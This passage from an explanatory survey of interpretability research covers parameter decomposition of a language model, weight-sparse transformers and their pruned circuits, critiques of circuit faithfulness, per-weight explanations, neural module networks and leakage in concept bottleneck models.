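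The researchers repeated the decomposition with different random starting points and compared each direction with its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity was about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. For ordinary transcoders, which imitate one layer at a time, it was 0.81. The number of active subcomponents is stable across runs, but the subcomponents themselves vary. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one.

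### Attention behaviours that span several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, although several heads can share a behaviour. A subcomponent can capture this shared behaviour because it covers a whole weight matrix and can affect all six heads in a layer.

Splitting the query and key matrices into subcomponents turns an attention score into a sum over pairs of one query and one key subcomponent. Each pair contributes

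(number read by the query subcomponent) × (overlap between the two write directions in that head) × (number read by the key subcomponent)

The overlap also depends on the distance between the two positions, because the network rotates queries and keys according to their positions in the text. The second layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents. That gives 720 pairs, few enough for a reviewer to find the strongest ones in each head.

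One pair of subcomponents makes the network attend to recent tokens. The query subcomponent is needed at 96.7% of positions and the key subcomponent at 99.8%. In several heads, the two interact most strongly at short distances. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect on average attention.

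One of these heads gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. A reviewer who studied heads separately would probably name it the "previous token head", and might miss that other heads do part of the same job. The name also wouldn't describe the remaining 40% of its attention.

The same query subcomponent works with another key subcomponent, which is needed at 16% of positions and responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to recent boundaries in the text. Some heads attend only a few tokens back, while at least one can attend to boundaries much further away. This information could help the network close a bracket or continue a list, but the researchers did not trace how later layers use it.

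In a third behaviour, the verb subcomponent described above helps the network detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". It works with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". This happens mostly in one head, and to a lesser extent in a second. The detector sometimes mistakenly connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

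The evidence is strongest for attention to recent tokens, because the researchers confirmed it by removing subcomponents. For the other two behaviours, they relied on the weights and on how the pairs contributed to attention in example texts.

### How the network predicts "her"

To see how subcomponents work together across layers, Bushnaq and colleagues studied the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the network gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a small set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction even if an adversary damaged the others. They found a circuit of 150 subcomponents and examined the two routes with the strongest direct effects on "her".

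One route starts at "princess". Subcomponents in the first layer respond to the word, and attention in the fourth layer carries a signal associated with women to the position of "lost". When the researchers removed the last subcomponent on this route from the full network, its top prediction changed to "his". The other route starts at "lost". Subcomponents in the third layer detect the verb and make pronouns more likely.

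For "The prince lost his crown", the researchers found a circuit of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the first circuit. The route from "prince" was less specific to gender than the route from "princess", because its subcomponents were active in both male and female contexts. This suggests that the network predicts "his" unless something in the text indicates a woman.

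The description of these routes is useful but incomplete. One subcomponent on the route from "princess" is active on female names and words about women but also in scientific texts, so it seems to have more than one meaning. The adversary could reduce the probability of "her" to 0.443 by damaging subcomponents outside the circuit of 150. For a smaller circuit of six subcomponents, which also predicts "her" when everything else is removed, the adversary reduced the probability to less than 0.0005.

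The connections in these circuits show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular input. They don't describe the function that turns one subcomponent's output into the next one's input, which may involve many neurons. A reviewer can follow the information from "princess" to "her" but can't calculate the prediction from the circuit diagram alone.

### Editing the weights by hand

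Editing a network is a good test of whether someone understands it, as with the change from −2 to −1 in the XOR network. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their language model put "o" after every colon that starts an emoticon, producing a surprised face, without changing how it handles other colons.

In the third layer, they found six subcomponents that are active on the first character of an emoticon but have little or no activity in other contexts. They edited one of them. The edit leaves the read direction v alone and replaces the write direction u with one that makes "o" more likely:

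W' = W − (u + αd)vᵀ

Here d is a unit vector that raises the score for "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's value is negative on emoticons, so the two negatives cancel.

The hand edit worked as predicted, but it also somewhat affected other text. The researchers compared it with a standard method called LoRA, which learns a small correction to the weights from examples. With 10 examples, LoRA caused less disturbance in the text around emoticons than the hand edit did, but it did no better across text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both.

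The researchers say they picked this case because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The experiment therefore shows that some subcomponents are understood well enough to edit, but not how common such subcomponents are. A hackathon project, described in *Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition* on LessWrong, gives a second example from the same model. Its author trained selected subcomponents instead of the whole network, and got better results after switching to the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German.

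### How much the subcomponents leave out

If the subcomponents capture the network's mechanisms, then keeping only the needed ones should preserve its predictions. To measure this, Bushnaq and colleagues found the point in the original network's training when it predicted text as well as the reduced network does. They call the fraction of training completed by that point the share of pretraining compute recovered.

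| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones, with others randomly reduced | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With the unneeded subcomponents masked, the network predicts about as well as one trained with 8% to 27% of its pretraining compute. These percentages look worse than the losses do because predictions improve slowly late in training, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large share of the compute. The researchers found only one comparable result, in which a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10% of the compute. But the two language models are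 so different that the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

The adversary causes more serious problems. The table shows how far the predictions diverge from the original network's as the adversary takes more steps to find damaging masks.

| Adversarial steps | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A network that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the masked network does worse than one that ignores the text completely, even though the adversary can change only subcomponents that supposedly don't matter.

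Bushnaq and colleagues reply that they do not aim for complete robustness. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits add a little noise to the output, and this noise mostly cancels out. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents affect a score, half adding 0.1 and half subtracting 0.1. Removing a random selection would typically shift the score by about 0.5, but an adversary could shift it by 5 by removing only those that subtract. It would be odd to call all 100 subcomponents needed because of a combination that random removal would almost never produce.

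This is a good argument against demanding perfect robustness, but it may not explain all the failure. The researchers had already tried to prevent the adversary from exploiting such noise by requiring it to use the same choices for all 128 texts in a batch, so it could not tailor them to a single text. They also say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and expect that better training could improve it considerably.

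They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make when they study or edit a network. For example, if someone removes the subcomponents needed for biology, the network should still work normally on other subjects. By that standard, failures that affect only a few inputs may be acceptable, but a reviewer would have to test the particular removals they plan to make.

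## Training a network so that its parts are readable

Researchers use sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition to find readable parts in a network that has already been trained. They can also change the network's design or training so that its own neurons and weights are easier to read. The reviewer then doesn't have to trust an added program, but the network may predict less accurately or need more computation to train.

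### Softmax linear units

One early attempt changed only the nonlinear function applied to the neurons. In an ordinary transformer, this function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons of a layer compete instead. If x is the list of totals that the neurons receive, the output of neuron i is

xᵢ × softmax(x)ᵢ

If four neurons receive totals of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the softmax gives the first one a share of about 95%, so its output is about 3.8. If all four receive a total of 1, each has a share of a quarter and an output of 0.25. The softmax therefore shrinks a feature spread over four neurons much more than a feature with its own neuron, which pushes training toward lining features up with neurons.

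In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what activates a neuron for 60% of neurons in the new networks, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

With the new function alone, a network predicted only as well as an ordinary network 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues removed this penalty by adding a step that rescales the layer's outputs to a standard size. But this step also enlarges the weak activations that the function had shrunk, so those activations can still carry features spread over many neurons. The researchers found some evidence of this and concluded that the design may make some features easier to read by hiding others. A reviewer could then name more neurons without understanding more of the computation.

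### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons instead. In an ordinary, dense transformer, every neuron has a weight to and from every channel of the residual stream. If a neuron can have only a few nonzero weights, it is harder for the network to spread a concept over many channels, because each extra channel uses up one of those weights.

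A weight of exactly zero can't be an interference weight (an apparent connection between unrelated features). In an online post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls this certainty the big advantage of the approach.

Training repeats two steps:

1. The training procedure adjusts all the weights in the usual way to improve the network's predictions.
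2. In each weight matrix, it keeps a fixed fraction of the weights, those furthest from zero, and sets the rest to zero.

For example, if a matrix contains the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.3, 0.1, −0.05 and 0.02 after an update and the rule keeps two of them, 0.9 and −0.7 stay and the other four become zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update moves it further from zero than one of the kept weights. The network starts dense, and the fraction of weights kept usually shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The researchers also limited the activations, typically keeping the largest quarter at each point in the network.

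These transformers were trained on Python code written by other language models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Each network also had a separate table showing which tokens tend to follow the current one. The table is dense but easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to learn those patterns.

Deleting more weights from a network of a given width made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel similarly found that more accurate image networks tend to have less readable units.

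### How to extract a circuit

Even a network with few connections is too large to read from end to end, so Gao and colleagues looked for the circuits behind particular behaviours. They wrote 20 tasks, in each of which the network has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. For example, it has to:

- close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, to match the one that opened it;
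- close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list;
- follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable is a set or a string;
- continue a loop with "in" or a colon, depending on whether it began with "for" or "while".

A circuit here is a set of nodes and edges. A node can be a neuron, an attention channel (a single entry in an attention head's query, key or value), or the point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual stream channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

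To find a circuit, the researchers prune the network, which here means removing nodes while leaving the weights alone. Each node has an adjustable number between −1 and 1. If the number is above zero, the node stays. Otherwise, its activation is frozen at its average over the training text, so it no longer carries any information about the current input. An optimiser adjusts these numbers to minimise

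task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where a larger c gives a smaller circuit. Switching a node on or off is abrupt and gives the optimiser no slope to follow, so it uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The choice of nodes is the same for every example of a task and every position in the text. The researchers usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. For each combination of network and task, they used 256 pruning runs to tune the settings.

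On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network that predicts the training text equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, the network became much worse at that task.

Some of the sixteenfold difference may come from the unit of measurement. Gao and colleagues mainly count edges, and in a dense network almost every possible edge exists. A circuit of ten channels and ten neurons that read from them has 100 edges in a dense network but perhaps 20 in a sparse one. Counting nodes would avoid this problem.

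### The circuit that closes strings

The simplest circuit the researchers interpreted determines how to close a string. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

First, two neurons in an early layer respond to the token that opened the string. One has a positive activation for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it distinguishes the two.

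Second, an attention head in a later layer uses the detector's signal as its key and the quotation mark's type as its value. The query at the final position is about the same regardless of the text, so the head attends to the earlier token with the largest key, which is the opening quotation mark. The head then copies the type to the final position, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

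As a made-up example, suppose the head's score is 5 for the quotation mark and 0 for each of nine other tokens. The softmax then gives the mark about 94% of the attention. If the type is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for all other tokens, the head outputs about 0.94 for a double mark and about −0.94 for a single one.

This explanation covers all three kinds of knowledge about each neuron: when it is active, how it computes its activation and what effect it has. It also treats the head's query as constant, which is nearly but not exactly true. When the researchers replaced the query with a constant throughout the training text, the prediction loss increased by about 18% as much as it did when they removed the head's output.

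A component could still have another role outside the task. One node in this circuit also behaved as expected on ordinary code. Its value was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. But Gao and colleagues chose this example because it was unusually clear, and they say only some of the nodes have a single meaning throughout the training text.

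### The circuit that counts brackets

A harder task is to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. Here the network has to keep track of how many brackets are open, and the circuit does this by averaging:

1. The token for an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream.
2. An attention head combines these channels into a single value, which is high for opening brackets. The head attends almost equally to every position, so its output is the average of this value over the text so far. It writes the average to another channel, which represents the depth of the list.
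3. A second head turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. This head can direct its attention to a "sink", an extra term in the softmax that absorbs attention without adding anything to the output. If the depth is low, nearly all the attention goes to the sink. If it is high enough, the head attends to the text and makes two closing brackets more likely.

Suppose the value is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, and the second head responds to averages above 0.15. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 for a flat list with one opening bracket and 0.2 for a nested list with two, so the network answers correctly in both cases.

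The same arithmetic predicts that the network would make two mistakes. It would close a 20-token nested list with one bracket instead of two, because the list's two opening brackets give an average of only 0.1. It would also close a ten-token flat list with two brackets instead of one if a comment before the list contained a stray opening bracket, because the extra bracket would make the average too high.

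Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in their network. The complete network, like the pruned circuit, failed on long nested lists, and the errors varied with the activation of the depth channel. This is much better evidence than a low task loss, because the explanation correctly predicted how the complete network would fail on inputs not used in the pruning.

Dense networks with similar abilities also made mistakes on long lists. They may count brackets in the same way, but long lists might also be harder for small networks in general.

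The depth channel's activation has three meaningful levels, for text outside any list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one, which makes it harder to describe than a component that is only on or off. The researchers tested how often nodes need more than two levels by forcing every node in their circuits to take one of only two values. The circuits still worked for many tasks, but not all. Allowing more nonzero weights tended to make two values sufficient, but it also made the circuits larger. A network whose nodes are easier to describe may therefore have circuits that are harder to follow.

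### Reading a circuit without knowing its task

Pruning starts from a task that someone has already thought of. To discover what a network does, a reviewer would have to start from the weights and follow every edge that touches a component, including those that belong to other behaviours. Gao and colleagues counted these edges for the three circuits they interpreted.

| Circuit | Parts examined | Edges touching them | Could a reviewer trace it without the task? |
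|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | Probably |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 | Probably not |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | Perhaps not |

The last column gives the researchers' own opinion. The string circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges, so even in this simple case a reviewer would have to explain or rule out the other 32. The bracket circuit involves about 47 edges per channel. Its description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges.

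The third circuit determines whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. When the code first defines the variable, one attention head copies the variable's name to the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a second head uses the copied name to find that token and copies the type to the new position. The researchers consider this a partial explanation.

Each of the three interpretations took a researcher about a day, although Gao and colleagues had chosen the tasks because they looked simple. That time included removing nodes that the automatic pruning had mistakenly left in and changing activations to check the descriptions. For the bracket circuit, they also merged parts that seemed to do the same job. They warn that merging can hide superposition, so they first checked that one part's activation could largely be replaced by a multiple of the other's.

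### When pruning invents a circuit

A circuit may perform a task in a different way from the complete network, in which case it is unfaithful. Drori (2026) looked for such cases in four small transformers trained on simple stories, and reported the results in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Three were sparse, with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, and one was dense, with 1.4 million.

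Drori first repeated the main comparison on three language tasks, measuring circuits by nodes instead of edges. Sparse networks had smaller circuits on two of the tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse networks had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin. So the advantage of sparse networks doesn't come only from counting edges, but it may depend on the task.

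The pruned circuits looked interpretable, but Drori found four reasons to distrust them.

**Pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task.** One of the ordinary tasks was to continue a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the altered version, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The network had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right.

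The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size partly distinguishes the real circuit from the nonsense one. The network already distinguishes male from female names, so pruning only had to connect that distinction to the wrong words to produce the nonsense circuit. But a reviewer who knew only that a circuit had 30 nodes and high accuracy could not tell that the complete network never behaves this way.

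Pruning can remove an important attention pattern. In the complete network, one head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. This still works because the remaining value channels are active almost only on names, so the other tokens contribute very little. A reviewer who studied only the circuit would miss how the complete network selects the name.

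**Some nodes had different meanings in the pruned and original networks.** One node's activation was negative on female names in the pruned network but positive on male names in the original. Another node seemed to detect questions after pruning, but in the original network its activation at the end of a sentence didn't show whether the sentence was a question. Removing nodes can cause such changes because it alters the inputs to the nodes that remain. A label based on a node's activations in the pruned network may therefore describe behavior that pruning created.

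**Circuits that worked on the test examples could fail on others.** The task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. The examples used for pruning always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed on them either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender.

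The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The complete network was correct on 81% of those sentences and 89% of the others, so it can't have relied mainly on the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and the circuit reached the target loss in 77 runs. Many of these 77 circuits used only the second name and failed almost completely on same-gender sentences, so an accurate description of one of them would be wrong about the complete network.

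### How far the criticism reaches

According to the post, Drori's results show a problem with the pruning method, not with training sparse networks. A better method might find faithful circuits in the same networks, and those circuits might still be smaller than the ones in dense networks, but this experiment can't show whether either is true.

The criticism also applies less directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues. They froze removed nodes at their average activation, while Drori set them to zero after finding that this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, but using them would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter on the post had generally found the opposite, that averages give smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues also checked the circuits for three tasks by hand, but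 not those for the other 17. They used the bracket circuit, one of the three, to correctly predict mistakes by the complete network.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. They compare them with a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which has two requirements. If a reviewer says that two activations of a node mean the same thing, swapping them should not affect the result. If a reviewer says that a node is irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it takes on ordinary text should not affect the result either. Their circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks. The second was much harder to meet than the usual test, which fixes an irrelevant node at its average value.

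A pruned circuit can behave in ways the complete network doesn't, partly because pruning can remove some effects and keep others. Suppose four nodes add 3, −3, 2 and −2 to the score for the word "when". Their effects cancel in the complete network, so it has no tendency to predict "when". If pruning keeps only the nodes that add 3 and 2, the score rises by 5 and the circuit predicts "when" reliably. Pruning can create such a behaviour in many more ways when a network has thousands of nodes.

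Another comment on Drori's post suggests fixing this by removing only some of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen either at random or by an adversary, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they train their decompositions. In the example above, the circuit would then have to work whether or not the nodes that add −3 and −2 are present. If both are present, the score returns to 0 and the circuit fails, as it should.

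Drori also tried a more limited repair, which kept the scale a transformer applies to the residual stream before its final output at its original value. Pruning leaves a smaller total in the stream, so the transformer would otherwise enlarge whatever remains, and a few nodes could then have a much bigger effect than they had in the complete network. The repair made the circuits much larger. It helped one network with same-gender sentences but made another worse at them, so it doesn't solve the whole problem.

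### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid misleading circuits is to study individual weights in the complete network, without pruning it for a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can say when a single nonzero weight matters. Their method is automatic:

1. A program sets the weight to zero and measures how much the network's predictions change at each position in a collection of text.
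2. A language model sees the positions where the change was largest, with up to eight tokens on either side. It writes short computer functions that answer yes or no at every position, such as "is this token a digit?"
3. The program tests up to 100 of these functions and keeps the best.

The test compares the network's loss under different conditions. Let D be the increase in loss when the weight is zero everywhere. The program then restores the weight only at positions where the function answers yes, and measures the increase that remains, D₁. Finally, it restores the weight only where the function answers no, which leaves an increase of D₂. The two scores are

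recovery = 1 − D₁/D

inverse = 1 − D₂/D

A good description has a recovery close to 1 and an inverse close to 0. For example, if D is 0.0010, D₁ is 0.0001 and D₂ is 0.0008, the recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.2. The overall score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75.

The function may return yes at no more than half of all positions. Otherwise, a function that always returns yes would get a perfect score. One that returns yes at a random half of the positions would score about 0.5, so it would not pass.

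This test is stricter than asking a language model whether a description fits a text, because the score comes from running the network. Chen found that a rule can do well on the language-model test without reading the description. Running the network also measures when a weight affects the predictions, which the activations alone would not show.

The researchers studied weights in the neuron layers of four networks: a sparse one from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense one from Drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. They tested each weight's description on the text used to write it, then on new text, and finally on ten more new pieces of text. In the last test, a weight counted only if its average score was reliably high.

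| Network | Same text | New text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Each figure is the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The best comparison is between Drori's two networks, because they were trained on the same stories. Gao and colleagues' network was trained on Python code, which may be easier to describe with rules about single tokens.

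Weights with a larger effect on the loss were easier to explain. The method explained up to 20–30% of these weights in the sparse networks and 0–3% in the dense ones. However, dense networks have few such weights, and the sample from Pythia contained none whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the same work, gives 17–35% for sparse networks and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures match the "new text" column of the table, which includes weights of every size but requires only one successful test. The full paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse networks, which doesn't match any of the columns. The last column has the most cautious figures, with about one nonzero weight in seven passing in the best network.

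The share of interpretable weights also depends on which language model writes the functions. It varied by up to about 30 percentage points across four models, but was always higher for the sparse networks than for the dense ones. The comparison between sparse and dense networks is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

Most of the successful descriptions are simple. For one weight, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from", and it accounts for practically all of the weight's effect. Another weight helps prevent the network from closing a string too early. A function given only the current token described this weight badly, scoring −0.98, but one also given the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. Other weights may have failed the test only because the functions couldn't express what those weights respond to, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

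People can also learn more from individual weights than from a neuron's activation. One neuron in Drori's sparse network is most active on speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced", so a reviewer would probably call it a speech-verb detector. It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Some raise the activation on speech verbs, while others lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", on "would" and "could", or after certain punctuation. The label describes the result of these weights but not how they produce it. Several of the weaker weights did not pass the test individually, so this account is partly an interpretation of the weights as a group.

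Even a perfect score shows only that the reviewer knows when a weight matters. The reviewer may still not know what the weight contributes to the computation at those positions or how it works with other weights.

### The price of sparse weights

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense networks of similar ability, both to train and to use. This is mainly because AI processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. When the nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, the processor has to either multiply the zeros too or use slower circuits. On an H100, a common AI processor, the fast circuits can carry out about 989 trillion operations per second, and the slower ones about 60 trillion.

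Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to reduce the computation needed to train sparse networks. For example, many neurons currently become permanently inactive, which wastes part of the training. But the researchers don't expect sparse networks ever to be as efficient as dense ones, because even a specially designed processor would need extra space for the wiring that brings each scattered weight to the right place.

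Making an existing dense network sparse would take much less compute than training a sparse one from scratch, but deleting some of its weights after training may not make it easier to understand. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that doing this to an image transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead replace each dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

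W ≈ AB

The product AB passes through intermediate units. Each unit is a rank-one subcomponent that reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. The method chooses A and B so that their product gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of the network's activations. It doesn't train a new language model, and it reached the same accuracy as transcoders and other trained replacements with less than 1% of the data they used.

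In tests on GPT-2 and on Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, the resulting circuits usually needed fewer connections than those from the other methods. Most of these tests replaced only one matrix at a time. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2, they trained the nonzero values further to correct the small errors that could build up.

A unit with fewer connections should be easier to trace, but a person still may not be able to say what it does. Yan and colleagues also test each circuit by holding all the units outside it at their average activations. A circuit that passes this test could therefore be unfaithful in the ways Drori describes, although Yan and colleagues rank units by estimated effect instead of searching directly for the combination with the lowest loss.

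## Networks composed of separate modules

A reviewer of a sparse network still has to discover what each neuron does. Designers can instead build a network from smaller networks, called modules, and give each one a name and a job in advance. The reviewer then only has to check that each module does its job. But a module may not learn the job it was given, and modules may pass each other information that a reviewer wouldn't expect from their names. In mixtures of experts, a design common in large language models, nobody assigns the jobs, and researchers disagree about whether recognisable ones emerge.

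### Neural module networks

A neural module network answers a question in two stages. A parser turns the question into a layout of modules, and the modules then carry out the steps. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the layout is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The "find" module should mark every dog in the picture, "filter" should keep the black ones, and "count" should return the number in each group. The sentence is true if the two numbers are equal. A reviewer can inspect the layout and each module's output. For each box an object detector draws on the picture, "find" gives the probability that the box contains a dog, and "filter" gives the probability that it contains a black dog.

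Training usually rewards only the final answer. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the modules learn their jobs anyway. The networks judged whether a sentence correctly described two photographs. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have marked. The researchers gave the networks correct layouts, so the results depend only on the modules.

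They scored the modules using precision (the share of marked boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of correct boxes that the module marked). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if a picture contains four dogs and "find" marks one dog and one cat, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.33. The highest possible average in this experiment was 0.89, because the detector's boxes didn't always match the experts'.

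| Network | Correct answers | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| "Count" also sees the picture's visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| "Count" adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| "Count" also allows for overlapping and unlikely boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, with unrelated words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Same, with "find" and "filter" trained beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
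| Same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate modular network had the modules that performed their intended functions least well. In one case, its "count" module returned the correct number, three, even though its "find" module had assigned meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes in the picture. "Count" could do this because it had access to the picture's visual features and could locate the objects itself.

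A "count" module that receives only the probabilities can't do this, so training has to improve the modules that supply them. Simply adding the probabilities is too crude, because 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each would count as one object. The more careful version of the module has fewer than 300 parameters, which leaves it little capacity to learn other tasks.

A word passed to a module can also carry information about the words around it. The "find" module is supposed to receive only "llamas", but the language model that prepares its input mixes each word with its neighbours. In a sentence that mentioned eating, "find" marked no llamas, presumably because it was searching for llamas that were eating and the picture contained none. When the researchers hid the other words, it marked the llamas.

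Even the best network reached only about half of the possible score. Its modules did much better on common objects. The average was 0.71 when "find" searched for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins.

Subramanian and colleagues also used 215 annotated questions to study a network that answers questions about written passages. Training some of its modules on their own outputs reduced the error in the module outputs from 11.2 to 6.5, and answers improved slightly. Removing a module that could read the answer directly from the passage also made the others more faithful, but the answer score fell from 63.5 to 60.8.

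Networks with more faithful modules sometimes did better on new kinds of question. The researchers trained the text network on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". Training the modules on their own outputs raised its score on the new questions from 32.3 to 78.3. But the more faithful picture networks did no better than the others on unfamiliar layouts.

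### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two modules. The first, called the encoder, gives a value to each of a fixed list of concepts, such as "has a long beak". The second computes an answer from those values. A reviewer can inspect the values and correct any that are wrong before the second module uses them.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the modules:

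- In independent training, the encoder learns from correct concept labels, and the second module learns to answer from those same labels.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the second module then learns from the encoder's outputs.
- In joint training, both modules learn together by minimising λ × concept error + answer error.

Joint training with a small λ penalizes the encoder only slightly for inaccurate concept values. These values may then carry other information that improves the answer, which researchers call leakage. Parisini and colleagues show this in a task with two concepts, where the correct answer is "yes" if at least one is present. When λ was 1, the values for one concept already depended partly on the other. When λ was 0.01, the distribution of those values looked more like that of the final answer than that of the concept.

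### How a concept value can carry a second signal

A made-up model that tells waterbirds from landbirds has only one concept, "long beak". Half of the birds are waterbirds, and half of each group have long beaks, so beak length doesn't help tell the groups apart. But all the waterbirds, and none of the landbirds, appear in front of water. The encoder has learned to output 0.9 for a long beak if there is water in the background and 0.8 if there isn't. The second module calculates ReLU(10c − 8), where c is the concept value, and answers "waterbird" if the result is above 0.5.

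| Bird | Value for "long beak" | Second module's output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, long beak | 0.9 | 1 | Waterbird |
| Landbird, long beak | 0.8 | 0 | Landbird |
| Waterbird, short beak | 0.1 | 0 | Landbird |
| Landbird, short beak | 0.1 | 0 | Landbird |

If the four kinds of bird are equally common, the model is right 75% of the time. A reviewer who treats any value above 0.5 as "present" would find that the encoder never makes a mistake about beaks. They would probably conclude that the model recognises waterbirds by their beaks, when it actually uses the water.

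The hidden signal also makes corrections unsafe. Suppose the reviewer sees a value of 0.8 for a landbird that clearly has a long beak and raises it to 1. The second module's output becomes 2, and the model classifies the bird as a waterbird. If we instead round every value to 0 or 1, all long-beaked birds get the same label and accuracy falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also points out that when a real model has leakage, a reviewer can't read a value of 0.8 as an 80% probability that the concept is present.

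### Detecting and preventing leakage

Even accurate concepts can leak extra information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to decide whether a person is male. Researchers can test for leakage by giving the second module only concepts that should be irrelevant to the task. If it still answers well, those concepts must be carrying extra information.

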